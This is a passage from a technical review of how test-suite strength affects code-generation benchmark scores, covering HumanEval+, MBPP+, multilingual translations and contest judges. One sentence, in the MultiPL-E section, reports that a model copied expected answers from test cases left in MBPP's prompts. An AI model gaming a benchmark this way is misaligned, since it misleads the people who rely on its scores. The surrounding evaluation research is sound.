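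But Phind-CodeLlama's lead of six problems out of 164 is small. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) suggests as a rule of thumb that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as that of one model's score when both answer the same questions. For a score near 65% on 164 problems, that is 3.7 points, or about six problems. The lead is therefore about one standard error, and it would need to be about twice as large to be statistically significant.

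Eval-Arena, a project that compares thousands of pairs of models, reaches a similar answer. On HumanEval+, the smallest difference that was significant for any pair was 6.7 points, or 11 problems. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the test counts only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't, and calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven. Models with similar scores nearly always disagree on more than about 20 problems. If Phind-CodeLlama and ChatGPT disagreed on exactly 20, the split would be 13 to 7, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time.

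There is a more awkward problem in the study's own results. The reversal appears only under greedy decoding, which uses one program per problem. With sampling, Phind-CodeLlama was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests, by 71.6% to 69.4%. The other three reversals that Liu and colleagues name don't hold up either:

| Model said to have moved ahead | Rival | Greedy: HumanEval | Greedy: HumanEval+ | Sampled: HumanEval | Sampled: HumanEval+ |
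|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phind-CodeLlama | ChatGPT | 71.3 v 73.2 | 67.1 v 63.4 | 71.6 v 69.4 | 67.0 v 62.5 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | ChatGPT | 73.2 v 73.2 | 64.6 v 63.4 | 61.6 v 69.4 | 54.5 v 62.5 |
| SantaCoder | InCoder-6.7B | 14.6 v 15.9 | 12.8 v 12.2 | 16.6 v 15.6 | 14.2 v 12.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | InCoder-1.3B | 11.6 v 12.2 | 11.0 v 10.4 | 10.9 v 10.0 | 10.3 v 7.9 |

The same model leads before and after the new tests in all four rows of the sampled columns. Some other pairs change places, such as GPT-J and Vicuna-7B, but their original scores were within half a point of each other.

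Sampling also narrows the gap between the two models' false-pass rates, lowering ChatGPT's from 27% to about 18% and raising Phind-CodeLlama's from 13% to about 14%. Much of the original gap came from one set of 164 programs.

Among the 13 open models evaluated in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, the choice of problems affected the ranking far more than the extra tests did. Of the 78 pairs of models, two changed order between HumanEval and HumanEval+, and two between MBPP and its strengthened version, MBPP+. Twelve changed order between HumanEval and MBPP.

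Eval-Arena finds that HumanEval+ is worse than HumanEval at separating models by size. It divides the difference in score between a larger and a smaller model from the same series by the noise. The typical ratio for a doubling in size was 1.12 on HumanEval and 0.50 on HumanEval+. This ratio doesn't measure whether individual solutions are graded correctly, and a larger model isn't always better. But if the main goal is a trustworthy ranking, adding problems would probably help more than adding tests to the same 164.

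### MBPP+

Some of MBPP's few tests were also wrong. One task asks whether all the dictionaries in a list are empty, and a test includes the item `{1, 2}`. In Python that is a set, not a dictionary, so a program that follows the description literally ignores it, while a program that looks for any non-empty item counts it.

For MBPP+, EvalPlus kept 399 of the 427 tasks that MBPP's creators had cleaned up. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) reports an average of 105 tests per task for the current version. MBPP+ also fixed ambiguous task descriptions, according to *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Comparing MBPP+ scores with published scores for the full MBPP therefore mixes the effects of better tests, different tasks and clearer wording.

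Early EvalPlus leaderboard data avoid some of this because both scores use the same tasks. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 83.5% to 70.7%, GPT-3.5-Turbo from 82.5% to 69.7% and Gemini Pro from 72.9% to 57.9%. These drops are a little larger than GPT-4's on HumanEval.

Some of the drop came from faulty tasks in the new benchmark. In April 2024, EvalPlus removed 21 broken tasks, leaving 378, and told users to expect scores about 4 points higher. GPT-4-Turbo's drop of 12.8 points corresponds to 51 programs, and up to 21 of those could have been for tasks that EvalPlus later removed.

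Eval-Arena later found more errors by looking for tasks on which better models did worse than weaker ones, a sign that the expected answer may be wrong. One of its researchers inspected the ten most suspicious MBPP+ tasks and found that seven were faulty. One had a wrong reference answer, three contradicted their own instructions and three left out information the model needed. EvalPlus fixed three of the seven in June 2024 and credited Eval-Arena.

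Tasks that no model solves are another sign that a benchmark may have errors. In Eval-Arena's data, their share rose from 2.4% on MBPP (about 9 tasks) to 9.5% on MBPP+ (about 36), while their number rose only from six on HumanEval to seven on HumanEval+. The additional MBPP+ tasks may have difficult edge cases, but it's more suspicious when every model fails than when only the weaker ones do.

MBPP+ may be better than HumanEval+ for ranking models. Eval-Arena's documentation reports that larger models scored higher than smaller ones on MBPP+ in every series tested, but sometimes scored lower on HumanEval+. The smallest significant difference in scores was 4.2 points on MBPP+ and 6.7 on HumanEval+. MBPP+ has more than twice as many problems, which seems to outweigh their lower quality.

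### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best models now solve nearly all of HumanEval+. Li, Ko and colleagues (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026) ran recent models five times on each problem, mainly to check that their own testing software worked with an outside benchmark. To count as correct, a program had to pass both the original and the added tests.

| Model | HumanEval+ pass@1 | 95% interval | Problems solved in all five attempts |
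|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.2% | 92.0–98.2% | 94.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.8% | 91.1–97.8% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.9% | 90.6–96.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 89.3–96.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.8% | – | – |
| o3-pro | 90.7% | 86.2–94.8% | 88.4% |

These scores leave little room for the original tests to inflate results. A score can't exceed 100%, so Claude Opus 5 could gain at most 4.8 points from switching back to the original tests, compared with the 12.2 points GPT-4 gained in 2023. The original tests could still pass a large share of wrong programs, but few programs are now wrong.

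The ranking is even less informative than before. The intervals overlap almost completely. Li and colleagues ran eight models on both HumanEval+ and their own benchmark of business tasks, and the models' scores span only 4.5 points on HumanEval+, compared with 47 points on the business tasks.

Rerunning an old model can change its score by as much as these gaps. When Li and colleagues sent the problems directly to four older OpenAI models, the scores differed from the published ones by up to 4.9 points. On EvalPlus's leaderboard, GPT-4o scores 87.2% and GPT-4o-mini scores 83.5%. In the paper's own software, with the same tests, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-4o, at 85.4% to 84.8%.

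The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, asked GPT-4o-mini to answer in a structured data format, told it that it was an expert programmer and stressed that the task was important. Its HumanEval+ score was 12.2 points lower than the separate effects of the three changes would predict. This gap is as large as the drop in GPT-4's score when Liu and colleagues added their tests.

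Small models can still score very differently on strengthened test suites. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 34.1% and 78.0% on HumanEval+ and between 46.0% and 71.2% on MBPP+.

It's unclear whether the strongest models' remaining mistakes are still the kind that weak tests miss. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) tried five recent models on 24 HumanEval+ problems and found bugs in 3% to 12% of their first attempts. Most were simple mistakes, such as a loop that stops one number too early, that any test running the faulty code would catch. This goes against the 2023 trend of better models making mistakes that were harder to catch, but there can't have been many bugs to examine with only 24 problems.

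The best models' failures may have a different cause. GPT-6 Astra solved 155 of the 164 problems in all five attempts, but passed only 2 of its 45 attempts at the other nine. This pattern could arise if the model misread a description the same way every time, or if a test rejected correct programs.

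## Test suites carried over into many programming languages

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test only Python programs. To score models in other languages, researchers have mostly translated the original Python benchmarks, tests included, so a gap in the Python tests usually reappears in the Java or Rust version. The translated tests also have new gaps, because each language allows mistakes that the Python test writers had no reason to check for.

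### How MultiPL-E translates a benchmark

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) converts HumanEval and MBPP into 18 more languages, including C++, Java, Bash, Lua and Racket. Because the model writes the function body, only the function's name, its arguments and their types, the description and the tests need translating. A compiler of about 200 lines per language can do this, whereas translating whole programs automatically is hard.

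In one HumanEval problem, the function must return the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list, with `None` for either one that doesn't exist. The compiler first rewrites the line that names the function and its arguments. If the target language requires types, the compiler takes them from Python's optional type annotations or, for MBPP, infers them from the values in the tests. The description stays in English, but the compiler replaces Python terms, so a "list" becomes an "array" in JavaScript. Perl has no true and false values, so the compiler replaces them with 1 and an empty string in descriptions for Perl.

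The compiler then translates each test. The Python line below comes from HumanEval, with the function's name shortened. The other two are illustrations that follow MultiPL-E's rules.

```
Python:      assert lsi([1, 3, 4, 5, 6, -2]) == (-2, 1)
JavaScript:  assert.deepEqual(lsi([1, 3, 4, 5, 6, -2]), [-2, 1]);
Rust:        assert_eq!(lsi(vec![1, 3, 4, 5, 6, -2]), (Some(-2), Some(1)));
```

JavaScript has no tuples, so the pair of answers becomes an array. The test needs a function that compares arrays element by element, because JavaScript's `==` checks whether two arrays are the same object in memory, and a test that used it would fail every correct program. Rust requires `Some` around a value that could have been missing.

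Finally, the software adds the tests to the model's function, compiles the result if necessary and runs it.

Cassano and colleagues also removed the tests from MBPP's prompts, so a model can no longer copy the expected answers into its program, as one did for the Woodall numbers.

The translated version of HumanEval has 161 of the original 164 problems, because it leaves out three whose prompts contain extra Python functions. Two others use fixed tests instead of random ones. Translations into some typed languages omit up to five more problems, because their Python types have no equivalent in those languages. Scores in different languages can therefore cover slightly different sets of problems.

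### What the Python tests miss

The translated tests use the same few inputs as the originals, but an input that exposes a bug in one language may not expose it in another. ChatGPT's faulty Python program for HumanEval's problem 58, which turned a sorted list into a set, would be correct in JavaScript, where sets keep insertion order. It would be wrong in Java with a `HashSet`, but [6, 8, 1], the input that exposed the bug in Python, wouldn't reveal it. A small `HashSet` has 16 slots, while the Python set had eight, so 1, 6 and 8 come out in order. The test would need a number such as 16, which goes into slot 0.

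Other mistakes don't arise in Python at all, or show up differently there:

| Mistake | Language | Example | Input that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting numbers as text | JavaScript | `[10, 9].sort()` leaves 10 before 9 | Numbers of different lengths |
| Comparing number objects with `==` | Java | Two list elements that are both 128 count as different | Equal values above 127 |
| Testing for odd numbers with `n % 2 == 1` | C, C++, Java, JavaScript, Rust | `-3 % 2` is −1, where Python gives 1 | A negative odd number |
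| Exceeding the largest integer | Java, with 32-bit integers | 100,000 × 100,000 gives 1,410,065,408 | Large numbers |
| Forgetting that a value may be missing | JavaScript | `null + 1` gives 1, where Python would crash on `None + 1` | A missing value |

A suite that uses only positive single-digit numbers misses all five.

*Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues, 2022) describes another translated benchmark, MBXP, which converts MBPP into more than ten programming languages. One task printed in the paper, calculating the number of ways to choose k items from n, can overflow in Java. Its three tests, which come from MBPP, have the answers 10, 4 and 3. The converter infers types from the tests, and the Java version returns an `int`, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647.

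The Java solution printed in the paper passes all three tests. But it multiplies before it divides, and for n = 30 and k = 15 an intermediate product reaches 2,326,762,800, which is too large for an `int`. The method then returns −131,213,633 instead of the right answer, 155,117,520, which would fit. The same steps would work in Python, whose integers have no upper limit. Athiwaratkun and colleagues also had a model write reference solutions for MBXP, and a program like this one would pass the inherited tests.

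MultiPL-E makes overflow less likely by using 64-bit integers in Java and C++. In those two languages, however, it translates Python's floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, into a type with about seven, so 16,777,217, for example, becomes 16,777,216. The Rust translation keeps full precision.

### Compile errors, crashes and wrong outputs

More tests can affect only some kinds of failure, and the mix varies between languages. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, measured this for six models on 1,651 contest problems in five languages. The programs read text and print text, so the same tests work in every language without translation. These are some of the results:

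| Model and language | Test passed | Wrong output | Timeout | Crash | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, Python | 70% | 23% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Rust | 67% | 21% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Python | 38% | 34% | 10% | 17% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, C++ | 35% | 32% | 5% | 3% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Rust | 24% | 17% | 4% | 13% | 42% |

The figures are average shares of tests, so a program that passes half its tests gets half credit in the first column.

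A program that doesn't compile fails before any test runs, so adding tests can't change its result. Extra tests can only turn a pass into a failure caused by wrong output, a crash or a timeout.

The same mistake can cause different kinds of failure in different languages. A misspelt variable name stops a Rust program from compiling, but a Python program crashes only when it reaches the faulty line. A Python suite therefore needs good coverage to find mistakes that the Rust compiler finds without any tests. Integer overflow crashes a Rust program in the usual test configuration, while C, C++ and Java programs normally continue with a wrong value, which a test catches only if the error reaches the output.

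Strict compilers could reject programs that would have worked. Cassano and colleagues checked this for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, by running the programs without checking types first. The pass rate didn't change significantly, which suggests that most of the rejected programs were faulty.

Compile errors are also among the easiest mistakes to fix. When PROBE gave models the error messages and two chances to revise their programs, the share of Rust programs that didn't compile fell by 8 percentage points on average. Pass@1 rose by 6 points in Rust and 4 in Python. Giving models the compiler's messages might narrow a gap caused by compile errors, but better tests wouldn't remove it.

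### Running EvalPlus's tests in three more languages

Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, provide direct evidence of how adding tests affects scores outside Python. They started with the Java, C++ and JavaScript versions of HumanEval-X, a hand-made translation of HumanEval into those languages and Go. These versions have about seven tests per problem. They converted EvalPlus's tests into the three languages and rewrote reference solutions that couldn't handle them, bringing the averages to between 710 and 748 tests per problem.

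The strengthened suites omit tests that the Java and C++ type systems couldn't accommodate, such as lists that mix numbers and text. They also omit tests whose integers were too large for the revised reference solutions, so they lack some of the inputs most likely to expose an overflow.

One Java program that passed HumanEval-X but failed the new tests was supposed to return the distinct elements of a list in sorted order. It put them into a `HashSet` and never sorted them. The original test contained 0, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 123. The first five go into the slots with the same numbers and 123 goes into slot 11, so reading the slots in order happened to give a sorted list. Negative numbers fill the slots in the opposite order, so when given the numbers from −1 down to −6, the program returned −1 first and −6 last.

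Another example is less convincing. A C++ program for Fibonacci numbers passed the original tests but timed out on the 90th number because it recalculated the same values over and over. However, the function returns an `int`, and the 90th Fibonacci number, about 2.9 × 10^18, is over a billion times the largest value the usual 32-bit `int` can hold, so even a fast program couldn't have returned it. Either the paper simplified the example or the test rejects every correct program.

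The study mainly tested whether small changes to a prompt, such as typing errors, lead models to write worse code. The table shows scores for unchanged prompts, with one program per problem, first on HumanEval-X's tests and then on the converted EvalPlus tests.

| Model | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 6B | 16% → 14% | 14% → 12% | 16% → 12% |
| CodeGen 2B | 13% → 12% | 12% → 12% | 13% → 9% |
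| InCoder 6B | 11% → 10% | 12% → 9% | 13% → 10% |
| InCoder 1B | 2% → 2% | 10% → 9% | 8% → 5% |

JavaScript scores fell the most. Across the four models, between 21 and 25 of the 82 JavaScript programs that had passed now failed, compared with 10 to 14 of 80 in C++ and 5 to 8 of 69 in Java. These are ranges because the paper rounds the later scores. The number of tests can't explain the difference, because JavaScript had the fewest tests. The four models attempted the same problems, so a few badly tested problems or faulty conversions could account for much of it. Rabbi and colleagues also reworded some prompts to cover corner cases, which may have affected the comparison.

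The new tests changed the order of the languages for three of the four models. With the earlier tests, CodeGen 6B had 27 passing programs in JavaScript and 26 in Java. With the new tests, it had 19 or 20 in JavaScript and 23 in Java. But a score of 14% on 164 problems has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, or four to five problems, so neither lead means much. Within each language, the new tests broke some ties between models, but no model overtook another.

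Larger gaps between languages remained with the new tests. In a separate experiment, Rabbi and colleagues gave the models roughly the first half of each reference solution and asked them to finish it. CodeGen 6B scored 54% in Java, 44% in JavaScript and 22% in C++ with the original tests, and 54%, 41% and 20% with the new ones.

### Are PROBE's tests strong enough?

PROBE has 3 to 124 tests per problem, with an average of 19.61. Its experiments used at most ten per problem to save time, which brought the average down to 8.55, about as many as HumanEval has.

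Even a small set of contest tests can be demanding. One problem is to determine whether √a + √b is less than √c. A C program that calculated the square roots directly worked on ordinary inputs but failed a test in which the numbers were huge and the two sides were nearly equal.

PROBE's full suites also do well on the standard measures, with 94.1% branch coverage and a mutation score of 88.6%. But Nogueira and colleagues measured both only on Python solutions, so the results don't show whether the tests would catch an overflow in C. A language model wrote some of the tests for 255 of the problems, and nobody required it to include edge cases.

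In the companion study of shared mistakes, Nogueira and colleagues judged PROBE's test suites good enough to check basic correctness but too small to compare how programs fail. They added tests until every problem had at least 20, using fuzzing, which changes existing inputs at random and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. They then re-ran all of PROBE's programs, about 248,000, and used the results to select 224 problems that were neither too easy nor too hard.

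Fuzzing can produce inputs that break a problem's rules, so the study itself didn't use these tests. It used new suites with ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases per problem. The new suites' mutation score was 86.1%, slightly lower than PROBE's, although the selected problems also required longer programs. A high mutation score evidently doesn't guarantee that a suite covers the edge cases.

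The languages rank differently in the two studies. In PROBE, every model did best in Python, followed by C++ and Java, then C, and worst in Rust. In the companion study, Java came first with 45.0% of programs fully correct, followed by Python (42.6%), C++ (42.3%), Rust (36.2%) and C (34.8%). The stronger tests may have contributed to this difference, but the problems, models and prompts also changed. Re-running PROBE's programs on the fuzzed tests could have isolated the effect of the tests, but the paper reports only how many problems it excluded, not how scores changed in each language.

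### Which comparisons between languages hold up

Claims based on compile errors are the most secure. At most 58% of Qwen2.5 14B's Rust programs can be correct, no matter how weak the tests are, because the other 42% don't compile. The model scores 14 points higher in Python than in Rust, and stronger tests would erase that gap only if they rejected far more passing programs in Python than in Rust.

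Small differences are much less reliable. On MultiPL-E's version of HumanEval, Codex scored 2.3 points higher in JavaScript than in Python, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On the MBPP version, Codex did significantly better in Python than in every other language.

The wording of prompts can affect scores as much as the tests do. Cassano and colleagues' Perl prompts normally include code that names the function's arguments, and Codex scored 8 points lower without it. Switching from single-line to multi-line comments lowered Codex's PHP score by 3.1 points and raised its Racket score by 1.9. By comparison, the extra tests in Rabbi and colleagues' experiment lowered scores by up to about 4 points.

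That experiment covers only three languages and four weak models. Neither MultiPL-E nor PROBE reports scores for the same programs before and after adding tests, so these studies do not measure the effect for Rust, Go and most other languages, or for strong models. In Python, weak tests accepted a larger share of wrong programs from strong models than from weak ones. If the same is true in other languages, the order of GPT-4.1-mini's five languages could easily change, because it passes between 65% and 70% of tests in each.

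## Comparing contest benchmarks with official judges

HumanEval+ catches many wrong programs, but there is no independent record of how many it misses. Programming contests have such a record because contestants send their programs to an official judge, a server that runs each one on hidden tests and accepts it only if it passes them all within the time and memory limits. Experts write these tests to catch plausible wrong solutions, and contest sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder have labelled millions of programs right or wrong this way. Researchers can run a benchmark's tests on the same programs and count how often the verdicts differ.

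Benchmarks need their own tests because most sites keep the official ones private. Codeforces shows its tests after a contest, but it cuts off any longer than about 400 characters.

### AlphaCode's audit

DeepMind built CodeContests, a dataset of contest problems, to train and test its AlphaCode model. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how the researchers checked the tests in CodeContests, APPS and HumanEval. From each dataset they picked 50 problems that a small version of the model had apparently solved, and examined one passing program per problem by hand.

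| Dataset | Mean tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The third column, which the paper calls a false positive rate, is the share of passing programs that are wrong, so it depends on how often the model is right as well as on the false-pass rate. The small model had many chances to produce a false pass, with up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and 200 at each HumanEval problem. The samples are also small. The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true share could be between about 1% and 14%.

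Some APPS problems have far fewer tests than the benchmark's average. In *GenX*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) count only 5.2 tests per problem, on average, in the 5,000 APPS problems they used.

To add tests to CodeContests, the AlphaCode researchers made small random changes to existing inputs, as EvalPlus later did. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems from the validation and test sets if they had fewer than five hidden and new tests combined, or if all of these tests had the same answer. Part of the fall from 62% to 4% therefore comes from removing badly tested problems.

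Another 42% of the passing programs in the final version gave correct answers but were too slow for the contest's limits. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how such programs can pass. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root, and a naive program walks each path separately. This takes about a million steps on a typical random tree with 100,000 nodes, but five billion if the nodes form a single chain. Small random changes to short inputs are unlikely to produce a long chain, and Codeforces cuts off the long official tests.

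### Tests that reject correct programs

The AlphaCode researchers examined only programs that had passed, so they couldn't find correct programs that the tests rejected. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes running CodeContests' tests on solutions the dataset lists as correct. Of the 122 test problems with Python solutions, 35 had at least one that failed.

Some of the altered inputs broke the problem's rules, for example by including a zero where the problem requires a positive number. Correct programs can do anything on such an input, and 30 of them may agree while others crash. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 67.1% of CodeContests' 1.18 million generated tests were valid. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems examined, at most a tenth of the correct programs passed the tests.

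CodeContests also compares each output with one stored answer, although many contest problems have several valid answers. A common task, for example, is to order jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on, and there can be too many valid orders to store. Judging these problems requires a special checker, a program that tests whether an output is valid. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *CodeElo* that about 30% of problems have no unique answer, and He and colleagues needed special checkers for 25.4% of their problems.

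A missing checker can affect some models more than others. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that collects new problems from contest sites, also uses stored answers. *GVS5H* (2026) reports that re-judging four LiveCodeBench problems by the original contest rules changed 104 of 118 sets of results, by varying amounts.

For CodeContests+, a language model writes a generator program for each problem and about 20 commands that make it produce inputs of different sizes and shapes. The model also writes a validator, a program that checks every input against the problem's rules. If an input breaks a rule, the model gets the error message and tries again. A third program, the checker, decides whether a solution's output is correct.

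Wang and colleagues evaluated CodeContests+ on 1.72 million human submissions, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones per problem. They counted a problem as well tested if its tests classified at least 90% of each group correctly. With 25 tests per problem, CodeContests+ had over 80% more well-tested problems than CodeContests had with 101. With 98 tests per problem, it had nearly twice as many as CodeContests. Most of the improvement evidently came from better tests and checkers, since the version with a quarter as many tests as CodeContests achieved most of it.

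### How far local scores differ from the judge's

He et al. built HardTests, a set of 26,600 problems with tests meant to catch slow programs. GPT-4o wrote some small inputs directly and wrote programs to generate larger ones. If a problem's answer was yes or no, GPT-4o wrote a separate generator for each answer, because random inputs might nearly all have the same answer. It also described flawed solutions, such as brute-force search, and wrote generators for inputs that would make them fail or run out of time. A validator removed illegal inputs. The expected outputs came from up to eight human solutions and were used only if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs.

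They then tested model-written programs, which makes the study especially useful for judging benchmark scores. Three models each wrote ten programs for 1,253 problems. He and colleagues submitted the Codeforces programs to the live judge and ran the AtCoder ones on official tests. They report precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct programs that pass. Dividing recall by precision gives roughly the number of programs that pass the local tests for every one that the judge accepts:

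| Local tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, easiest problems | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest problems | GPT-4o, easiest problems | GPT-4o, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 0.82 | 5.05 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| CodeContests | 1.00 | 9.25 | 0.95 | 1.59 |
| HardTests | 1.03 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

TACO is another contest dataset, and a language model wrote its test inputs directly. It understates both models' scores on the easiest problems because its tests wrongly reject more programs than they wrongly accept. On the hardest problems, all three sets of tests inflate the scores, and they inflate those of Qwen, the weaker model, far more. CodeContests' tests passed about nine of Qwen's programs for each one the judge accepted, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4o. The ninefold figure is rough, because Qwen's recall figures on these problems move in steps of five points, which suggests that it wrote only about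 20 correct programs. But the greater inflation for Qwen fits the earlier calculations, in which a model that rarely succeeds gets a larger share of its passes from weak tests.

A researcher who had only human submissions would have seen almost no gain in precision from HardTests. On 800 Codeforces problems, average precision for programs written by people was 78% with CodeContests' tests and 79% with HardTests. For Qwen's programs, it was 52% and 79%. One reason for the difference is that 30.0% of the models' wrong programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the human ones. The two experiments also used different problems, which may have contributed.

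### Why studies disagree about the same tests

Three later studies scored CodeContests and its successors on labelled submissions and also proposed tests of their own.

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write three validators and three checkers per problem and keeps whichever do best on 40 trial cases. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs its tests on programs known to be right or wrong, gives GPT-5 the misjudged programs and has it revise the test generator up to three times. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) copies the Codeforces practice of "hacking", in which contestants look for an input that breaks somebody else's program. A model is given a wrong program that passed the existing tests and writes an input meant to make it fail.

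Each cell gives the false-pass rate, then the false-failure rate.

| Tests | Zhou and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Shi and colleagues, problems without special checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7%, 46.3% | 18.5%, 14.8% | 23.7%, 1.0% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6%, 31.6% | 10.7%, 16.2% | 14.3%, 4.0% |
| HardTests | 12.1%, 25.8% | 10.8%, 31.9% | 20.8%, 1.7% |
| The study's own tests | 3.7%, 14.1% | 9.1%, 10.6% | 3.7%, 4.1% |

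CodeContests' false-failure rate is 46% in Zhou and colleagues' study and 1% in Shi and colleagues', partly because Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs before scoring any of the test sets. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of their false failures to such inputs. Invalid inputs also make wrong programs fail, so they can make a flawed test suite look strict. This may be why CodeContests has the lowest false-pass rate of the three older sets in the first column and the highest in the last. Both false-failure and false-pass rates are therefore comparable only within a study.

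By Zhou and colleagues' figures, 1 − a − b is 0.46 for CodeContests and 0.82 for AutoCode. If models made the same kinds of mistakes as these contestants, a true 10-point gap between two models would appear as 4.6 points on CodeContests and 8.2 on AutoCode.

Every study's own tests have the lowest false-pass rate in its column, which is reason for some suspicion. Cai and colleagues scored their final tests on the same programs that had guided the revisions, though three rounds of revision only modestly raised the share of wrong programs rejected, from 89.4% to 90.9%. *AetherCode* (2025) reports that its tests, partly curated by experts, classify every collected program correctly, but they may do worse on new ones. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025), Luo, Huang and colleagues picked wrong programs for variety, and the best test-writing methods caught only about 60% of them.

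AutoCode's tests for 720 recent Codeforces problems come closest to matching an official judge. Models wrote 33 programs for each problem, and the local and official verdicts agreed 98.7% of the time. The judge accepted a quarter of the programs. With a false-pass rate of 1.3% and a false-failure rate of 1.2%, the local tests would give a score of 25.7% instead of 25%. Zhou and colleagues used a newer model to write these tests than for the larger comparison, and the problems and programs also differed, so it's hard to say why agreement was so much higher.

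Shi and colleagues also found that their added tests lowered the scores of five model configurations by 1.7 to 3.5 points. GPT-5-Mini went from 0.2 points behind Gemini 3.0 Flash to 0.2 points ahead. The researchers call this a rank reversal, but gaps that small are practically ties.

### Submitting programs to the live judge

The simplest way to get the official judge's verdict is to submit programs to the contest site. AlphaCode's Codeforces results came from the site itself, so the flaws in CodeContests didn't affect them. Quan and colleagues used this approach in their benchmark CodeElo, in which a bot submits each model's programs to Codeforces and reads the result. The programs face the hidden tests and the official special checkers, and they run on the same machines as everyone else's submissions. Using the same machines matters because a slower computer could push a correct program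 over the time limit.

The benchmark then depends on a website that somebody else runs. Quan and colleagues allowed only eight attempts per problem to avoid burdening the site, and they think this limit slightly lowers the ratings. They used past contests because Codeforces restricts AI in live ones, and they held back their submission software until they could seek permission to release it. Shi and colleagues argue that nobody should use public judges for automated testing, because it could slow the service for human contestants.

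CodeElo reports an Elo rating, the scale that Codeforces uses to rank people. For each contest, it finds the rating at which a person would be expected to finish where the model did. These ratings are much less stable than the verdicts they are based on. For most models, the standard deviation between contests was 300 to 500 points, although averaging over 54 contests reduced it to about 50. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports that changing the order in which a model's programs were submitted could shift its rating by 394 points, because failed attempts before a success reduce the score. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 2070 in one division of contests and 948 in an easier one.

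Some contests publish their tests, so researchers can run the judge themselves. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) does this for the USA Computing Olympiad. It re-runs every program on the official tests and keeps only those that get their original scores, which guards against differences between machines.

### When the judge is wrong

Quan and colleagues say that submitting to Codeforces gives "zero false positives", which is true only if the official tests never miss a bug. Official tests can also be wrong themselves. Wang and colleagues mention an incorrect test in the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest.

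In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong programs among 20,375 that AtCoder had accepted. They gave a coding agent the problem description and one correct solution, and it wrote up to 50 test inputs without seeing the official tests or the programs being checked. Eight accepted solutions supplied the expected output, a validator confirmed that each input was legal, and slow but simple brute-force solutions settled disputes.

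These checks cleared 140 of the 729 programs that failed repeatably. A larger vote among accepted programs went in favour of 125, and the other 15 had only small rounding differences. The remaining 589 were wrong, or 2.9% of those accepted. Five agents together found 906 wrong programs, or 4.4%. People reviewed a sample of 203 findings and overturned none.

The official tests were still slightly better than any one agent's. They caught 93.6% of the programs that AtCoder had rejected for reasons other than time limits, while the agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2%.

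Errors in the official labels limit how precisely anyone can score a benchmark's tests. If 3% to 4% of accepted programs are wrong, a perfect suite would reject them and appear to have a false-failure rate of 3% to 4%. Shi and colleagues' tests have a rate of 4.1%, which they attribute to hidden bugs in accepted programs. AtCoder's error rate makes that plausible, but Shi and colleagues used other problems. Confirming it would require checking the programs one by one, as Xie and colleagues did.

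## Experiments on how many tests are needed and which kind

HumanEval+ has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval, but a benchmark may not need nearly that many. CodeContests+ used a quarter as many tests as CodeContests and judged contest programs better, so the choice of tests matters as well as their number. Most projects that strengthen a benchmark change both at once. A few experiments separate their effects, either by cutting down a large suite or by comparing suites of the same size.

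### Cutting HumanEval+ from 764 tests to 16

Liu and colleagues tried to shrink HumanEval+ without letting more wrong programs pass. They treated this as a set-covering problem, which meant finding the fewest tests that together meet every requirement the full suite meets, such as executing a particular branch of the code. Finding the smallest set can take too long, so their method repeatedly picks the test that meets the most remaining requirements.

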